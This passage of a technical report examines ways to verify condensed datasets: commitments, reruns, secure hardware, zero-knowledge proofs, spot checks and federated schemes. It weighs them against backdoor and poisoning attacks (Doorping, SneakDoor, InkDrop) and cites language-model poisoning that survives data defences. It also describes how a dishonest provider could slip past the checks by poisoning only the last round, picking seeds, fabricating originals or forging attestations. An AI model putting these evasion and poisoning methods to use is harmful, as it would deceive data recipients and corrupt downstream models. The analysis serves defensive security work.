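Supporting the second claim starts with fixing which original the provider means. Otherwise it could describe one collection to the recipient and condense another. A commitment does this without revealing the data. In its simplest form, the provider picks a long random number $r$, puts it in front of the original dataset $T$ and publishes the hash:

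$$c = H(r \,\|\, T)$$

*ZKPROV* (2025), a proposed system for proving which datasets a language model learned from, describes a commitment as hiding, meaning that $c$ reveals nothing about $T$, and binding, meaning that the provider can't later present a different dataset that gives the same $c$. Hiding depends on the random number, because without it someone who had all but one of the records could try candidates for the last one until the hash matched.

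Hashing the whole dataset at once is awkward if the provider later wants to show only a few records. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing each record separately, then hashing the results in pairs and repeating this until one hash remains. For 50,000 photographs, the tree has 16 levels. The provider can therefore prove that one photograph belongs to the committed original by sending it with 16 hashes, which take up 512 bytes in total.

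*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) builds a tree of this kind in which each entry combines a training example, its label and a note of its source, licence and preprocessing. The provider can't change the notes after publishing the commitment, but the tree doesn't show whether they were true to begin with.

A cryptographic commitment to the original data doesn't show that the condensed dataset was made from it. To show that, someone can repeat the stated procedure, run it in secure hardware or produce a mathematical proof that it turns the original into the condensed dataset.

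### Running the condensation again

The simplest check is to give the committed original to an independent party, who runs the same program and compares the result with the provider's file. This is practical for small datasets. Even 400 rounds of Doorping on CIFAR-10, with the extra trigger adjustments, took less than two hours in one setting. But the checker has to see the original, so most recipients can't do the check themselves.

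The checker's file may also differ slightly from an honest provider's. Computers round after almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. *Verde* (2025) explains that GPUs, the chips that run most machine learning, divide long sums among many parallel units, and different GPU models divide them differently.

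*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some replace extremely small numbers with zero. Different chips can also generate different "random" numbers from the same seed, the value that is supposed to make a random sequence repeatable. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that one common function gave identical random values on five types of GPU for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 one of them, the older T40, gave different values. The starting noise for 100 CIFAR-10 images has 307,200 values, well above that limit, although a condensation program might draw it with another function.

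Condensation is likely to magnify rounding differences. A tiny change in an early synthetic image changes the network trained on it, which changes the next update to the images. The checker could accept files that are nearly identical, but a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding might also let through a subtle manipulation.

Researchers have largely solved the hardware problem for ordinary training. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote a library that runs every operation in a fixed order and gives identical results on several kinds of processor, but runs more slowly. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, instead reproduced the behaviour of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. Their method matched the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly in every test, across three chip designs and three number formats, and requires no extra work from the original trainer.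 Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but a complete check would also have to cover the other operations.

A checker doesn't always have to repeat the whole computation. For OPEN-1B, a language model, Donaghy and colleagues published the training data and regular snapshots of the model, so that many volunteers can each repeat a few steps. Liu and Sharma (2026) automate spot checks in *Training Witnesses*. Their system records a short summary of the model after each update, links the records so that nobody can edit an earlier one unnoticed, and repeats randomly chosen steps. For a language model with two billion parameters, training with this system took at most 1.19 times as long and 1.11 times as much memory as ordinary training.

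If the system repeats each step with probability $p$, its chance of catching at least one of $k$ invalid steps is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$, a provider who cheats in all 400 rounds of a condensation gets caught 98% of the time, but one who cheats in a single round gets caught 1% of the time. A single round may be enough, because the provider could condense honestly for 399 rounds and swap in poisoned images during the last. The checker should therefore always repeat the final rounds. Donaghy and colleagues make a related criticism of older statistical checks on training, which could miss a backdoor that needs only a few data points.

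Liu and Sharma's fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the records. They assume the trainer can't copy or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption if the provider is determined.

Finally, the provider shouldn't choose the random seed alone. Otherwise, it could condense the same data a hundred times with different seeds and deliver the version with the most effective backdoor, and a repeat run with that seed would reproduce it exactly. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a protocol in which the party making a proof and the party checking it generate random values together. Using a similar protocol after the provider has committed to its original data would remove most of the provider's freedom to choose among seeds.

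### Running it in secure hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and from the computer's administrator. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. The provider could condense its data there privately, and the hardware would provide evidence of what happened.

1. The processor loads the condensation program into the protected area and records the program's hash.
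2. The program reads the original dataset and checks it against the published commitment.
3. The program condenses the data and computes the hash of the result.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the program's hash and both datasets' fingerprints.
5. The recipient checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the program's hash belongs to a program it accepts.

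In the signed report, called an attestation, the hardware itself identifies only the software it loaded, so the program has to add the fingerprints of its input and output. The recipient, or someone it trusts, also has to read the program's source code, because a valid attestation for a program that plants backdoors would show only that the program had run correctly.

Until recently, this was practical mainly for light computations. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely used protected environments run on ordinary processors, where full-scale training is often impractical. Its method therefore keeps the sensitive steps in the protected environment, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU and checks a random sample of the results. Newer NVIDIA chips extend the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026)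 describes how the recipient gets one report for the processor and another for the GPU, while encryption protects data sent between them. Condensing CIFAR-10 takes only one GPU, so this approach should be feasible and need far less computation than a mathematical proof.

The main weakness is that the recipient has to trust the hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes commercial services of this kind as joint products of chip makers and cloud companies, so a recipient may depend on both. Researchers also keep finding flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, cites TELESCOPE, an exploit that leaks data from Intel's protected environment by reading performance counters. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server records the traffic to its memory and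 extracts keys that sign attestations.

Physical attacks are especially relevant here because the provider under suspicion may own the computer. If it obtained the signing keys, it could forge an attestation for a condensation that never took place. The recipient could insist that the condensation run in a reputable company's data centre, but the provider would then have to send its records there, even if in encrypted form.

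### Proving it without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data it used or relying on special hardware. The provider would publish the condensed dataset, commitments to the original data and the random seeds, and a proof that the stated procedure produced the condensed dataset from that data and those seeds. Anyone could check the proof, often in under a second.

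Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work for neural networks. The prover writes the computation as a long list of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The checker then asks random questions that a prover with any false value would almost certainly answer wrongly. For example, each entry in a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, and a method called sumcheck can verify a sum of about a million terms ($2^{20}$) in 20 short rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left. For operations that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table prepared in advance.

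Producing the proof is slow, though checking it is quick. The prover has to work with large whole numbers instead of the short approximate numbers that GPUs handle well, and account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with seven billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the program handles the layers one at a time. That step trains only a small add-on to the model, so it should be easier to prove than a step of full training.

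Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, and Xia and colleagues each collected published figures on the resources needed to prove training. Kaizen and ZKAudit prove full training steps for image classifiers, while VeriLoRA and the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* prove steps that change only a small add-on to a language model. The systems ran on different hardware and at different security levels, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale.

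| System | Model | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters, small add-on | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Size not reported, small add-on | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on two to four GPUs |

VeriLoRA's steps take about 1,000 times as long to prove as to run. Proving times may fall quickly, however. Xia and colleagues cite a company's claim, which has not been peer-reviewed, that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (word fragments) per second. That is about 20 times faster per token than their figure for an earlier system with a 13-billion-parameter model, but the two figures are for different tasks on different GPUs, and neither involves training.

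In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves the model's score on that data rather than proving the training itself. This takes 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, however long the training took. Such a proof wouldn't help much with a condensed dataset, because the recipient has the downstream model and can already measure its score.

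*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that a proof of training can hide the training data but not the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret. A provider may dislike making the procedure public, but the recipient needs to know it because a proof about an unknown program would be useless.

### What the nested loops add

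Condensation would cost much more to prove than ordinary training because it trains networks inside another optimisation. For gradient matching, a rough count of the equivalent number of training steps is

$$\text{steps} \approx R \times M \times (4C + I)$$

Here $R$ is the number of networks with new starting weights, $M$ is the number of times the program updates the synthetic images for each network, $C$ is the number of classes, and $I$ is the number of training steps after each update. The factor of 4 allows for comparing the real and synthetic gradients of one class and working out how each pixel affects the difference.

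Suppose the program uses 1,000 networks, ten updates per network, ten classes and 50 training steps after each update. These values are plausible for a condensed CIFAR-10 with ten images per class.

$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times (4 \times 10 + 50) = 900{,}000$$

At Kaizen's 882 seconds per step, the proof would take about 25 years. Proving an ordinary training run of 1,000 steps at the same rate would take about ten days, so the nested loops multiply the proving time by 900 in this example.

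If a smaller network cut the time per step by a factor of 30, the proof would take ten months instead of 25 years. The provider could also record the whole condensation first, then prove different steps on different computers at the same time. With 1,000 computers, the 25-year proof would take nine days, but the total computing would stay the same.

Distribution matching should take less computation to prove because it has no inner training. If it needs 20,000 updates, and each takes about as much computation as one training step per class, then ten classes require 200,000 steps. Proving them at Kaizen's rate would take 5.6 years, which is still far too slow for a dataset that someone can condense in an afternoon.

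These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and some difficulties could increase the computation needed. Gradient matching has to calculate how a gradient changes when a pixel changes, a step that ordinary training doesn't need. The proof would also cover a version of the program that uses whole numbers, and the rounding might make the condensed images less useful. For large image sets, the provider would have to prove that it trained the teacher correctly and that every soft label came from that teacher. With 50,000 synthetic images and 300 altered views of each, there would be 15 million labels, which would take almost six months to prove at one second per label.

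No published system appears to prove that a condensed dataset was produced from a given original. The closest work includes *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, which binds a training run to a committed dataset, but the run produces a model, not a condensed dataset. It also includes *From Compression to Accountability* (2026), which covers condensed datasets but protects the owner's copyright and doesn't help the recipient. That paper describes research on protecting these datasets as limited.

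A narrower proof might be more practical. A provider who claims differential privacy needs to show that it limited each record's influence and added enough noise. Xia and colleagues list a system, VeriDP, that proves this for ordinary private training in 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per sample on a single processor core. At 8.5 seconds per sample, one pass through the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 would take about five days. A similar system for condensation would let a recipient confirm a privacy claim that it otherwise has to take on trust.

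### Testing the proofs on the known attacks

If proofs of condensation required little compute, and every provider published a commitment to its original data and a valid proof of the condensation procedure, this would expose some of the known attacks.

Doorping would fail the check because it keeps changing the triggered photographs during condensation, so the data can't match a fixed commitment. A provider could openly prove that it had run Doorping correctly, but the recipient would then see that the stated procedure optimises a trigger.

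The provider might get round this by running Doorping privately, saving the triggered photographs from all 400 rounds, and committing to an original that contains every version. With 500 triggered photographs per round, this would increase a CIFAR-10 original from 50,000 photographs to about 250,000, which might look suspicious. The provider would also need to control which photographs the program uses, so that each round gets those with the right trigger. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* derives this selection from a seed, and drawing the seed after the commitment would prevent the provider from controlling it.

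SneakDoor and InkDrop would pass a proof of correct condensation, because Yang and colleagues tamper only with the original data and then condense it with the ordinary objective. If the provider commits to the mixture of real and altered photographs, the proof would correctly show that the provider condensed the committed data by the stated method. Relax-trigger would pass for the same reason.

| Manipulation | Provider's signature | Proof of the stated procedure |
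|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added by an interceptor | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Doorping | Doesn't expose it | Exposes it, if the provider can't choose the order of the data |
| Relax-trigger, SneakDoor or InkDrop | Doesn't expose it | Doesn't expose it |
| Deleting one group's records beforehand | Doesn't expose it | Doesn't expose it |
| Giving rare records less weight during condensation | Doesn't expose it | Exposes it, unless the stated procedure includes the weights |

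Such proofs would therefore stop the cruder behaviour during condensation but leave dishonest providers with the attacks that are hardest to see. Attackers would lose little by being limited to these, because SneakDoor, one of these attacks, nearly always worked in its main tests.

A provider could go further and fabricate the original, which would make the proof almost meaningless. Suppose it designs ten poisoned images for each class by any method, then commits to an "original" containing 500 copies of each, which gives the usual 5,000 images per class. The stated procedure is distribution matching that compares averages over the whole class and, as is common, starts from real records. If the program starts with one copy of each poisoned image, the averages already match, so it outputs the images unchanged and the proof is valid.

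This example would fail if the recipient could learn that most of the images were duplicates. A provider could prove some facts of that kind without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes counts, such as the number of examples with each label, and lets the trainer prove that its selections stay within limits on those counts. Counts might also reveal a careless SneakDoor provider's changes, because the altered images enlarge the target class. But the provider could restore the total by removing the same number of real images from that class. The provider also supplies the labels, so an altered cat image labeled "dog" counts as a dog.

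### Whether the original is genuine

Proofs still leave open whether the original data is genuine and correctly labelled. They can show that a set of numbers has a certain property or that a program processed it correctly, but not that a photograph came from a real camera or that the animal in it was a dog, unless someone or something trustworthy has already vouched for that.

A public original is a partial exception. If the provider claims to have condensed CIFAR-10, the recipient can download CIFAR-10, ask for the random number used in the commitment and check that the hash matches. SneakDoor would then fail, because a dataset that included altered photographs would have a different hash. But a recipient who has the original hardly needs a proof, except to avoid repeating the condensation. The public dataset may also contain records poisoned by an earlier contributor.

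For private data, signing could start earlier, when each record is created. Some cameras already sign photographs with C2PA as they take them, and a hospital scanner could in principle do the same. If every record in the original data had such a signature, a provider who later added a trigger to a record would invalidate its signature. The scheme would have to allow for legitimate changes, such as shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, perhaps by including them in the proven procedure. It would also leave the labels unprotected, because the camera doesn't supply them. A provider could make an unusual object the trigger by taking signed photographs of cats beside it and labelling them as dogs, and every signature would still be valid.

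The people who collect or label the data could also sign their work, but the recipient would then have to trust them, and may know even less about them than about the provider. Someone allowed to read the committed original has a better chance of finding the tampering. With SneakDoor, they could look for near-identical photographs labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, unless the provider had deleted the unaltered copies.

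## Sharing arrangements that leave less to trust

No signature or proof can show that an original dataset is genuine, so either someone has to inspect the original or the recipient has to rely less on any single original. The options depend on why the provider is withholding the data. A provider who only lacks bandwidth can open its records to spot checks. A hospital with confidential scans usually can't, so it needs an auditor, or a program that examines the scans without showing them to the recipient.

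### Spot checks on the original

Suppose a provider has a private collection the size of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 photographs in each of ten classes. In the dog class, 1% of the photographs are slightly altered cats with the label "dog". An inspector who looks at one random record from that class has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance of finding at least one in 300 random records is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

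If all 300 look right, the inspector can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the class is recognisably poisoned. Smaller amounts could easily go unnoticed. If 20 of the 5,000 records were poisoned, the inspector would miss them all about 30% of the time.

Most known attacks alter a larger share than that. In the strongest STL10 attacks by Yang and colleagues, altered images made up a third of the target class, so ten random records from that class would have a 98% chance of including one. At the lowest poisoning ratio they tried on STL10, 30 records would give a 94% chance. The naive attack mislabels about 450 of the 5,450 images in its target class, and 35 records would be enough for a 95% chance. Liu and colleagues found that this attack's success usually rose as the poisoned share of the whole original dataset went from 5% to 50%, so making it more effective also makes it easier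 to catch. These detection probabilities are calculated, since neither paper tested a spot check.

The sample has to come from the committed original, or the provider could keep a clean copy to show inspectors. The provider should first publish its commitment, which should cover both the labels and the photographs. The recipient then picks record numbers at random, and the provider sends those records with the hashes that tie them to the commitment. The recipient also needs evidence that the provider condensed the committed original, such as a repeat run or an attestation.

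An inspector who drew 300 records from the whole collection would get only about 30 dogs. The 50 bad records are 0.1% of the whole, so the chance of finding one falls to 26%. Drawing 3,000 from the whole, the same number as 300 from each class, would bring the chance back to 95%, but only because the classes are equally large. Suppose a rare class has 500 records, five of them poisoned. A random 3,000 from the whole collection would include at least one of the five 27% of the time, compared with 99% for 300 drawn from that class. Sampling class by class is therefore safer, particularly against attacks that put all their altered records in one class.

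For ten classes, the 3,000 photographs and their hashes come to about 11 MB, which takes nine seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. Looking at each photograph for three seconds takes two and a half hours in total. The recipient then has 3,000 real training photographs, which would probably train a better model than 500 condensed images. A recipient who has the time and bandwidth for this check on small photographs may therefore not need the condensed dataset.

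Ordinary label errors make the results harder to interpret. If 2% of an honest provider's labels are wrong, 300 records will contain about six errors, and adding 1% poison raises that to nine. Chance alone often produces a difference of three. The inspector would need about 2,600 records from a large class to tell a 2% error rate from a 3% one with 95% reliability, and would have to know that 2% was normal. The pattern of errors may not help much, because honest labellers also mislabel cats as dogs.

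The inspector may also fail to recognise the poison. InkDrop picks the source images that a model already finds most like the target class, and a person may be unsure about the same images when viewing them at 32 by 32 pixels. If the inspector recognises only half of the altered images, the chance of finding at least one among 300 records falls from 95% to 78%.

A check of the labels would miss poisoned data that is correctly labelled. A provider could photograph real dogs beside an unusual object that appears in no other class, so that a model might learn to associate the object with dogs. An inspector would find every dog correctly labelled, but might notice the object if it appeared often. It isn't clear that such a trigger would survive condensation. For language models, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned text that survived 11 defences applied to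 the data, including paraphrasing every sample.

### Checking an original that has to stay private

An independent auditor can do the same check under a confidentiality agreement and sign a report that identifies the commitment. The auditor can examine the whole dataset instead of a sample. Looking at 50,000 photographs for three seconds each would take about 42 hours, and software could search for near-identical images with different labels. The auditor could also repeat the condensation. Auditing medical scans would cost much more because it requires specialists, who would need 250 hours to review even 3,000 scans at five minutes each.

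The recipient has to trust the auditor instead of the provider, which is an improvement only if the auditor is competent and has no reason to please the provider. It would help if the recipient or both parties together chose the auditor. An audit also lets another stranger see people's records, so it may be impossible where the law or patients' consent doesn't allow that.

Alternatively, the recipient can write the condensation program and the provider can run it on site. Only the condensed dataset and a short report leave the provider's site. If the provider runs the program unaltered, it can't adjust a trigger during condensation, reduce the weight of rare records or try random seeds until it gets the result it wants. The recipient may still want an attestation that the provider did not change the code.

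The program could also run checks that the recipient can't run without the original data. It could train one model on the original and another on the condensed dataset, then report both accuracies so the recipient knows what to expect. It could count the records in each class whose labels differ from a model's predictions, without releasing any of them. A provider using SneakDoor would still have tampered with the records beforehand, but an unusual number of mismatches in one class might reveal the tampering. This is untested, and a determined provider who had seen the check could adjust the altered images until they passed.

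This arrangement requires the provider to trust the recipient's code, which could be written to leak private records. A condensed dataset of 100 images could contain 100 real photographs. The provider would want to read the code, insist that condensation start from noise or images from outside the private data, and look at the output before sending it. Condensing a small collection takes a few hours at most on one GPU, so reviewing the code might well take longer than running it.

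The recipient can collect a small test set of its own and keep it secret, whatever the provider allows. Testing on this set can reveal low accuracy, many wrong labels or poor performance on a particular group, but not a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A recipient who worries about one group should collect extra examples of it, because with only 100 photographs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.8 points if the true accuracy is 65%.

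### Combining several providers

A recipient can also avoid depending on one provider. In *Distilled One-Shot Federated Learning* (2020), each client condenses its own data and sends the synthetic samples, labels and learning rates to a server, which trains one model on the combined set. This takes one round of communication and reduces traffic by up to three orders of magnitude. Holland, Thapa and colleagues (2024) say in *One-Shot Collaborative Data Distillation* that the combined set is worse when the clients' data differ. In their method, clients contribute to a set that represents all the data together, still in one round.

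Merging condensed datasets probably does little to dilute a backdoor. If five hospitals send 100 images each and one is dishonest, that hospital supplies a fifth of the training data. In ordinary training sets, altering about 1% of the samples is often enough to plant a backdoor. The honest hospitals' images don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to ignore it. SneakDoor might be less effective, since honest hospitals would supply correctly labelled examples of the classes it tries to confuse. A single round also gives the server only one chance to notice anything odd about a client. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes repeated, resource-intensive detection as impractical in federated settings.

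The recipient would get better protection by keeping the datasets separate, training one model on each and letting the models vote. This is the partition defence described earlier, with providers in place of groups of samples. If five of seven models answer "cat" and two answer "dog", one dishonest provider can change only one vote, leaving "cat" ahead four to three. The guarantee is useful here because the attacker doesn't control the other providers' data. However, each model learns from only one provider's data, which may reduce accuracy, and a single firm might pose as several providers.

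In the federated scheme from Arazzi and colleagues, the clients jointly refine one synthetic dataset by gradient matching instead of each sending a finished one. With five clients, the resulting dataset trained models about as well as one condensed in a single place. Accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points in 14 of 15 tests. The exception was traffic signs with 50 images per class, where the jointly refined dataset gave 71.1% accuracy instead of 75.6%.

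In the next experiment, an attacker controlled just under half of the clients (one of three, two of five or four of ten) and used them to run Doorping. The attack succeeded nearly every time with three clients. Its success rate fell with five and ten, most clearly on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs.

Arazzi and colleagues attribute the fall to dilution, because each client has less influence in a larger group. But the attacker's share of the clients rose from 33% in the group of three to 40% in the two larger groups. Perhaps the malicious clients optimised separate triggers that interfered with one another, in which case attackers who agreed on one trigger might do better. The experiment covers only Doorping, not attacks that hide altered records in a client's data before condensation begins. The result is encouraging for large groups but doesn't justify much confidence in a group of five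 hospitals.

Ordinary federated training, where clients send updates to a model, provides more evidence. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites quantitative work in which combining many clients' updates diluted the effect of mislabelled, poisoned data until it was small. *FedGraph* (2026) reports a similar pattern when clients fine-tuned a language model together. With simple averaging and apparently ten clients, one standard attack succeeded 13% of the time with one compromised client, 15% with two and 73% with three. The paper's defence reduced all three rates to zero, although it identified a lone attacker only 30% of the time.

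An attacker who designs the trigger carefully may not need a large share of the clients. In *Let's focus*, Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which the server trains most of an image or text model on public data and the clients train only the last layers. A single malicious client used condensation to pack features of the target class into a trigger, then placed the trigger where the model's attention was highest. The attack's success rate averaged about 80% and reached 96.7%, and none of the six defences they tried stopped it in every setting.

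Many defences look for clients whose updates differ from the majority's. *FedLAD* (2025) points out that clustering-based defences stop working once more than half of the participants are malicious. Below that level, detection can be very good. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tested six poisoning attacks with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. On one artificial benchmark, its method detected nearly all of the malicious clients under four of the attacks, but did less well under the other two. These results measure detection and final accuracy, not whether a hidden trigger succeeds.

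A server with its own clean data doesn't have to rely on most clients being honest. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only an honest server with a trusted dataset and one honest client. But the method groups clients by their loss, and a backdoored model can have a normal loss on clean data. *SD-CSFL* (2026) instead uses synthetic data to score how irregular each update is, and reports an 80% reduction in backdoor success rates. Its mathematical guarantee limits how often the server wrongly rejects honest clients but doesn't limit how many malicious ones it accepts.

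Established defences such as Krum and trimmed mean would need adapting before they could protect federated condensation. These filters look for outliers among model weights, while the server in Arazzi and colleagues' system combines changes to images. Arazzi and colleagues leave the adaptation to future work.

### Other ways to share the data

Condensation is only one way to let someone learn from records they can't have in full. The table compares it with four others.

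| Arrangement | What it reveals | Main cost | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed dataset | Sometimes near-copies of real records | Some accuracy and variety | The original and how the provider condensed it |
| Subset of real records | Those records in full | More images for the same accuracy in small sets | The choice of records, and correctly labelled poison |
| Differentially private synthetic data | Little about any one person, if the noise is right | Accuracy | The original, the generator and the amount of noise |
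| Federated training | Updates that may expose records | Repeated communication between many parties | Each client's data |
| Training in a secure environment | A finished model, which may expose records | Supervised access for every new model | Any records that nobody inspects |

A subset of real records is the easiest to check, because the recipient can look at every item and judge its label. Models trained on very small sets of real records are less accurate than models trained on condensed sets, but the gap mostly disappears for large photograph collections. In that case, a provider whose only constraint is bandwidth should probably send real photographs.

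Differentially private synthetic data protects the people in the original data better than ordinary condensation does, but it gives the recipient no more reason to trust its contents. It can also greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in Dong and colleagues' comparison on Fashion-MNIST.

Federated training keeps the records with their owners, but the updates sent to the server can expose them. Acting as a curious server, Arazzi and colleagues reconstructed recognisable CIFAR-10 images from unprotected updates. After the clients added the proposed protection, the reconstruction error rose from 0.80 to 2.42 and the images became unrecognisable. The protection changed the accuracy of models trained on the condensed data by about one point at most.

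In a secure environment, the recipient's program trains on the full original dataset, and only the finished model leaves. The recipient doesn't have to trust a condensation step and may be able to inspect some records under supervision. The model can still reveal who was in the data, unless the program uses a method such as DP-SGD. In Zhao and Zhang's tests, a model trained with DP-SGD exposed few members and was more accurate than one trained on the best condensed dataset made by starting from outside images. For a recipient who needs one model and can arrange access, a secure environment looks better than a condensed dataset. It is less convenient for someone who wants to try many models, since each one requires another session and, with differential privacy, adds to the privacy loss.

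Poison in the original data can still affect a model trained on it, and may affect it more than it would after condensation, which weakens some crude triggers. A recipient given the original therefore has just as much reason to inspect it as they would a condensed dataset.
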